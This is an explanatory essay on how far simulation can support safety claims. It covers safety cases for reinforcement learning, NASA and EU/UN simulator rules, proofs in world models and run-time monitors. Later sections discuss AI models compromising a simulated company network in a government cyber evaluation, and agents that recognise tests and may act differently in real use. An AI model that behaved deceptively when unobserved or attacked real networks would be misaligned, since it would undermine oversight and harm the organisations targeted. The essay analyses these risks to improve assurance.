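A simulated failure is useful only if someone follows it up. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage, and it predicted a hole deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. They discounted this because Crater had overestimated the damage in earlier tests, although the foam was hundreds of times larger than the projectiles in those tests. Managers did not pursue requests for images that might have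 shown the actual damage. The foam had broken a different part of the heat shield, on the front edge of the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard.

### Where AMLAS-RL puts the premise

A safety case divides a claim such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe on this site" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, does this for machine learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, has six stages: system safety requirements, requirements for the learned component, data, training, verification and deployment.

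The premise about model error belongs to the data stage because, in reinforcement learning, the simulator generates the training data. The requirements for good data therefore become requirements for the simulator. Imrie and colleagues ask that it reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment and give the policy the same kind of input it will receive in use. These requirements amount to limits on the error in the transition and observation models, although the method doesn't give a numerical limit for either.

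Their example is a small delivery vehicle. It has to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. All the results come from one simulator:

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, 1,000 runs | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' random test, 500 runs | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
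| Verifiers' test starting near the obstacle, 250 runs | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

Model checking calculates probabilities from a simplified mathematical model, which the verifiers built from another 5,000 simulated runs.

Simulation is most useful when it identifies a situation in which the policy does badly, as the test near the obstacle did. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to the data stage. With only 250 runs, the shortfall in successful missions could be due to chance, but the average time in unsafe zones was also over the limit of 20 steps. Even an average under the limit would not have shown that the policy met the requirement, because the requirement applies to each mission.

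The passes depend on a single assumption in the data stage, that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. This is harmless in a worked example without a real vehicle, but in a real safety case the whole argument would depend on it. The developers' result exceeds the 60% requirement by only 0.2 percentage points, so the vehicle would miss the requirement if it performed a quarter of a point worse in reality than in simulation. The sampling error alone is about 3 points either way. Model checking can't rule out such a gap, because its probabilities come from the same simulator. Its agreement with the tests shows only that the simplified model matches the simulator.

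Another difficulty is that a team gathers evidence about the simulator before training, so it has to check the simulator again with the finished policy. Imrie and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that the reward that engineers design in the training stage affects which states the policy explores. They leave this problem and a demonstration on a physical robot to future work.

### How official bodies judge a simulator

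NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, grew out of the *Columbia* investigation. NASA issued it in 2008 and revised it in 2016 and 2024. It rates a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including validation, the quality of the input data, uncertainty, and how sensitive the results are to the parameters. In the 2008 version, a simulation scores 2 for validation if it agrees with experiments on simple component problems, 3 if it agrees with experiments on the problem of interest, and 4 if it agrees with data from the real system.

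The standard also covers the mistake with Crater. Users must state the limits within which a simulation is valid and attach a warning to any result from outside them. They must also either estimate the uncertainty in the results, describe it in words, or say plainly that they have no estimate. Each project decides which ratings are good enough.

In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It allows evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, but approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The authority has to carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, such as staying in lane and reacting to a car that cuts in. The manufacturer still has to show that the vehicle is safe wherever it is supposed to operate, including in conditions that nobody tests.

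These physical tests can catch gross errors, but they provide little evidence about fault rates. The lane-keeping test, for example, has to last at least five minutes. Five minutes without a fault would rule out only rates above about one fault every 100 seconds, at 95% confidence by the rule of three. Evidence about rarer faults has to come from other sources, including the simulator.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to validate their simulation software against real measurements and state its assumptions and limitations. They must estimate the uncertainty that comes from the input data, the parameters and the structure of the models, carry it through to the results, and add a safety margin. For structural error, the regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches where possible, but this won't reveal an effect that all the models lack. The European Commission amended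 the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. According to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*, the change opens the way to mass-market approval of cars that park themselves.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must make a safety case and support it with simulation, track tests and real-world trials. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, adds that people must understand the tools well enough to know their limitations. A proposal from two weeks before the vote, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would add a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document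 the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

The rules come in two versions, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, because they fall under two treaties with different members. WAM expected them to take effect within about a month, but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official gave January 2027 as the expected date. Work on virtual testing for other vehicle rules is at an earlier stage. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* summarises a May 2026 workshop that left uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points still to be agreed.

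No rule can make a manufacturer list effects that it hasn't thought of. The European rules deal with such effects indirectly, through compulsory physical tests, and the UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor vehicles continuously once they are in service. This is a sensible response to unknown structural error, because real driving includes whatever the simulator leaves out, but it means that manufacturers will discover some of these effects on public roads.

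### Proving safety in a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that highly capable AI systems need stronger evidence than tests can give. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A world model, their term for an environment model, describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

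A proof of this kind covers every run that the world model allows, so it eliminates sampling error. For the robot with 10,000 clean runs, it could replace the limit of 3 in 10,000 on the simulated failure rate with zero. The real failure rate could still be higher by $\varepsilon$, which the proof does not bound. Andrew Dickson argued more generally in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give certainty about symbols and computations but not about the physical world.

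Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. At level 1 the model is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, at level 3 human experts have audited all of it, and at level 4 it is a formally verified simplification of the laws of physics. But even a level 4 model can be wrong about a particular room, because the laws of physics do not determine whether a drawer has a catch, so somebody has to check the drawer and include the catch in the model.

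They reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over a test report that leaves its main premise unstated, but an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough. This argument is weaker because an AI system can use feedback to correct its mistakes as it acts, and it needs only one plan to work, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen.

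### Allowing for more than can happen

A more practical reply is to *over-approximate*, which means building a world model that allows everything that could happen and more. Human behaviour is too complicated to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities. The proof then has to hold for every behaviour in the set.

A delivery robot that moves at 1.5 m/s, needs 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 3 m/s² stops within 0.8 seconds, after travelling about 0.8 m. If people can move in any direction at up to 3 m/s, someone could cover 2.4 m in that time. A robot that brakes whenever anyone comes within 3.3 m will therefore stop before anyone can reach it. The proof also covers cases that nobody had to anticipate, such as a pedestrian who stops in front of the robot to take a photograph.

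This is the best available answer to structural error, because it limits the effects of an omission without anyone having to identify its cause. But the limits can be wrong. A cyclist may approach at 6 m/s, or wet leaves may halve the braking. Wider limits would cover these cases, but even with the original ones the robot would hardly move on a busy pavement, because there is nearly always someone within 3.3 m.

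### Uncertainty without a probability

Another reply is to include the uncertainty in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, and the system provably meets its specification in the model for $n$ steps, then it meets the specification in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

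This is the overlap formula for accumulated error, and it is equally demanding. A robot that takes ten steps per second takes about 315 million steps in a year. A 99% guarantee for that year requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 3 in 100 billion. The proof provides no evidence that the model is that accurate.

They also suggest learning a probability distribution over many possible world models from data. Berk's theorem applies here too, so this does not help if every model omits the same effect.

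When there is no good basis for assigning a probability, economists call the uncertainty *Knightian*, after Frank Knight. A verifier can handle it by proving that the specification holds for every model in an uncertainty set, but the set still has to contain the real environment.

### Monitoring and a safe fallback

A system can also check its world model while it operates. For example, a robot can compare each prediction with its sensor readings, and if they differ too much, a simpler controller takes over and stops it. Dalrymple and colleagues want the relevant parts of a world model to be checkable in this way at run time. Imrie and colleagues describe a related safeguard that replaces the policy's action with one already known to be safe.

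Suppose reality departs from the model in 1% of runs, and each of those runs would end in an accident. If the monitor detects 90% of the departures in time, and the fallback works in 95% of those cases, accidents fall to about 0.15% of runs. The fallback also needs a model, but usually a much simpler one. Whether a wheeled robot can stop within a metre depends on its brakes and the floor, not on what the people around it intend.

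The 90% and the 95% are hard to check because both apply to situations in which the model is wrong, and the simulator does not produce those situations. Engineers can create some of them on the real machine, for example by fitting a catch to a drawer or adding weight to an arm. The European regulation similarly allows testers to introduce faults into a vehicle to see whether it reaches a safe state. Such tests show how well the monitor handles the departures that the people designing them thought of.

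Some machines cannot reach a safe state quickly. A wheeled robot can stop in a corridor, but a two-legged robot in mid-stride may fall if its motors stop. A monitor can also be too sensitive. If it checks ten times per second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000, it would stop the robot unnecessarily about every 17 minutes.

Monitoring and over-approximation work best together, because the monitor can check whether the world is still within the limits assumed in the proof. If the robot measures a person moving at 4 m/s, above the assumed limit, it can detect that its guarantee no longer holds and slow down before anything goes wrong.

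The 2024 paper set out a research agenda, and the British research agency ARIA funded the Safeguarded AI programme to pursue it. In 2026, official practice still relied on tests. The UN driving rules call for a safety case with simulated and physical trials, and the British government evaluated OpenAI's newest models by running them in a simulated network. Dalrymple and colleagues expect progress in automated theorem proving to make verification easier, but that progress would not show that the world model is right.

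### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for dangerous abilities, so a model's success in its tests is the bad outcome. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and gave AI models the task of taking control of its research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

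Sampling error is a minor concern. If GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate in this network were below 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The model error is harder to judge. The network runs real operating systems on virtual machines, so the direct result of a command should usually be realistic. The simulation differs from a real company mainly in what surrounds those machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main differences, and most of them probably push the result in a known direction:

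| Difference from a real attack | Likely effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody watching the network or responding | Too high for a company with a security team |
| More access at the start than AISI intended | Too high for an attacker who starts outside |
| The models' safeguards switched off | Too high for the public versions |
| Some Windows protections off, and no updates from September 2026 or later | Too high for a fully protected network |
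| No real users, cloud services or outdated systems | Unclear |
| No human help, and limits on budget and supporting software | Too low for a well-equipped attacker |

The missing defenders could change the result a great deal. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing and stopping an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and an attack of that length would escape notice about 20% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, and an attack of that length would escape notice about 1% of the time. Both models have perfect records in the simulation, but on these assumptions GPT-6.2 Astra would be far more dangerous. The 10% is invented, and the models might also act faster or less conspicuously if someone were watching.

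The extra access came from a mistake in setting up the network. The models still had no login credentials, but they began from what AISI calls a position of "assumed compromise". This may be fairly realistic for an attacker already inside a company's network, but the results are weaker evidence about whether the models could get in from outside. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately. The mistake also shows that people who build a simulated environment may not know everything in it, even with expert reviewers.

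Switching off the safeguards biases the result only if the claim is about the public versions. It is the right choice for testing whether the models have the ability at all, because safeguards could hide an ability that someone might later unlock. A developer could still argue that the public versions are safe, but would need separate evidence that the safeguards work.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may also be harder to attack than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team.

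The successes therefore can't be turned into a success rate for real attacks. They do refute any claim that these models can't compromise a hardened network without human help, at least from that starting position and with nobody responding. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures support much weaker conclusions, because the model might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup, as AISI acknowledges in Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). Predictions about such abilities have also been unreliable. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

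### When an agent recognises a test

An AI agent may behave differently if it notices that its surroundings are artificial, for example because the network has no real users or every file is new. These details are model errors in what the agent observes, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such errors make deceptive behaviour hard to rule out by testing.

Total variation distance shows how much recognition could matter. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of everything the agent observes before a decision, in the test and in real use. If the two settings are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess about which one the agent is in is correct with probability

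$$\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\big)$$

If an agent can guess correctly 90% of the time whether it is in the test or in use, the distance between the two must be at least 0.8. The probability that it acts harmfully could then be 80 percentage points higher in use than in the test. Even if it guesses correctly only 55% of the time, the difference could be 10 points, which is far too large for a claim about rare failures.

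When an agent recognises that it is being tested, some results are weakened more than others. The agent could appear less capable than it is, but it can't succeed at a task beyond its ability. The Astra models' successes are therefore good evidence of ability even if the models recognised the exercise. Those successes are poor evidence of what the models would choose to do in a real company's network, since a model might attack a practice target but refuse to attack a real one.

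### What a simulated claim should report

For the robot with 10,000 clean runs, a reviewer would need to know:

1. The exact version of the policy, the conditions of use and the measure of success. A performance gap found for one policy or measure may not apply to another.
2. How the team chose the simulated cases, and whether it fixed the policy before the test. The limit of 3 failures in 10,000 doesn't hold if this controller was the best of 50.
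3. Which simulators the team used for training, for selection and for the final test. A policy can pass by exploiting a mistake in a simulator that helped to produce it.
4. How long the simulated runs lasted compared with real use, since small errors can add up.
5. The results of all real trials, including failures, and how the team chose them. A corrected estimate from paired tests needs randomly chosen cases, or known probabilities of choosing each one.
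6. The error tolerance of the claim, in units that engineers can compare with the hardware, such as milliseconds of extra delay.
7. The known differences between the simulator and reality, with the direction in which each one biases the result.
8. The probability, or a range of probabilities, that the simulator is unsound for this claim, and the failure rate to expect if it is. A report that leaves this out treats the probability as zero.
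9. What the robot does when reality departs from the model, and how well this worked when engineers caused such departures on purpose.
10. For an AI agent, any evidence that it can tell the test from real use. A failure to find such evidence does not show that it can't.
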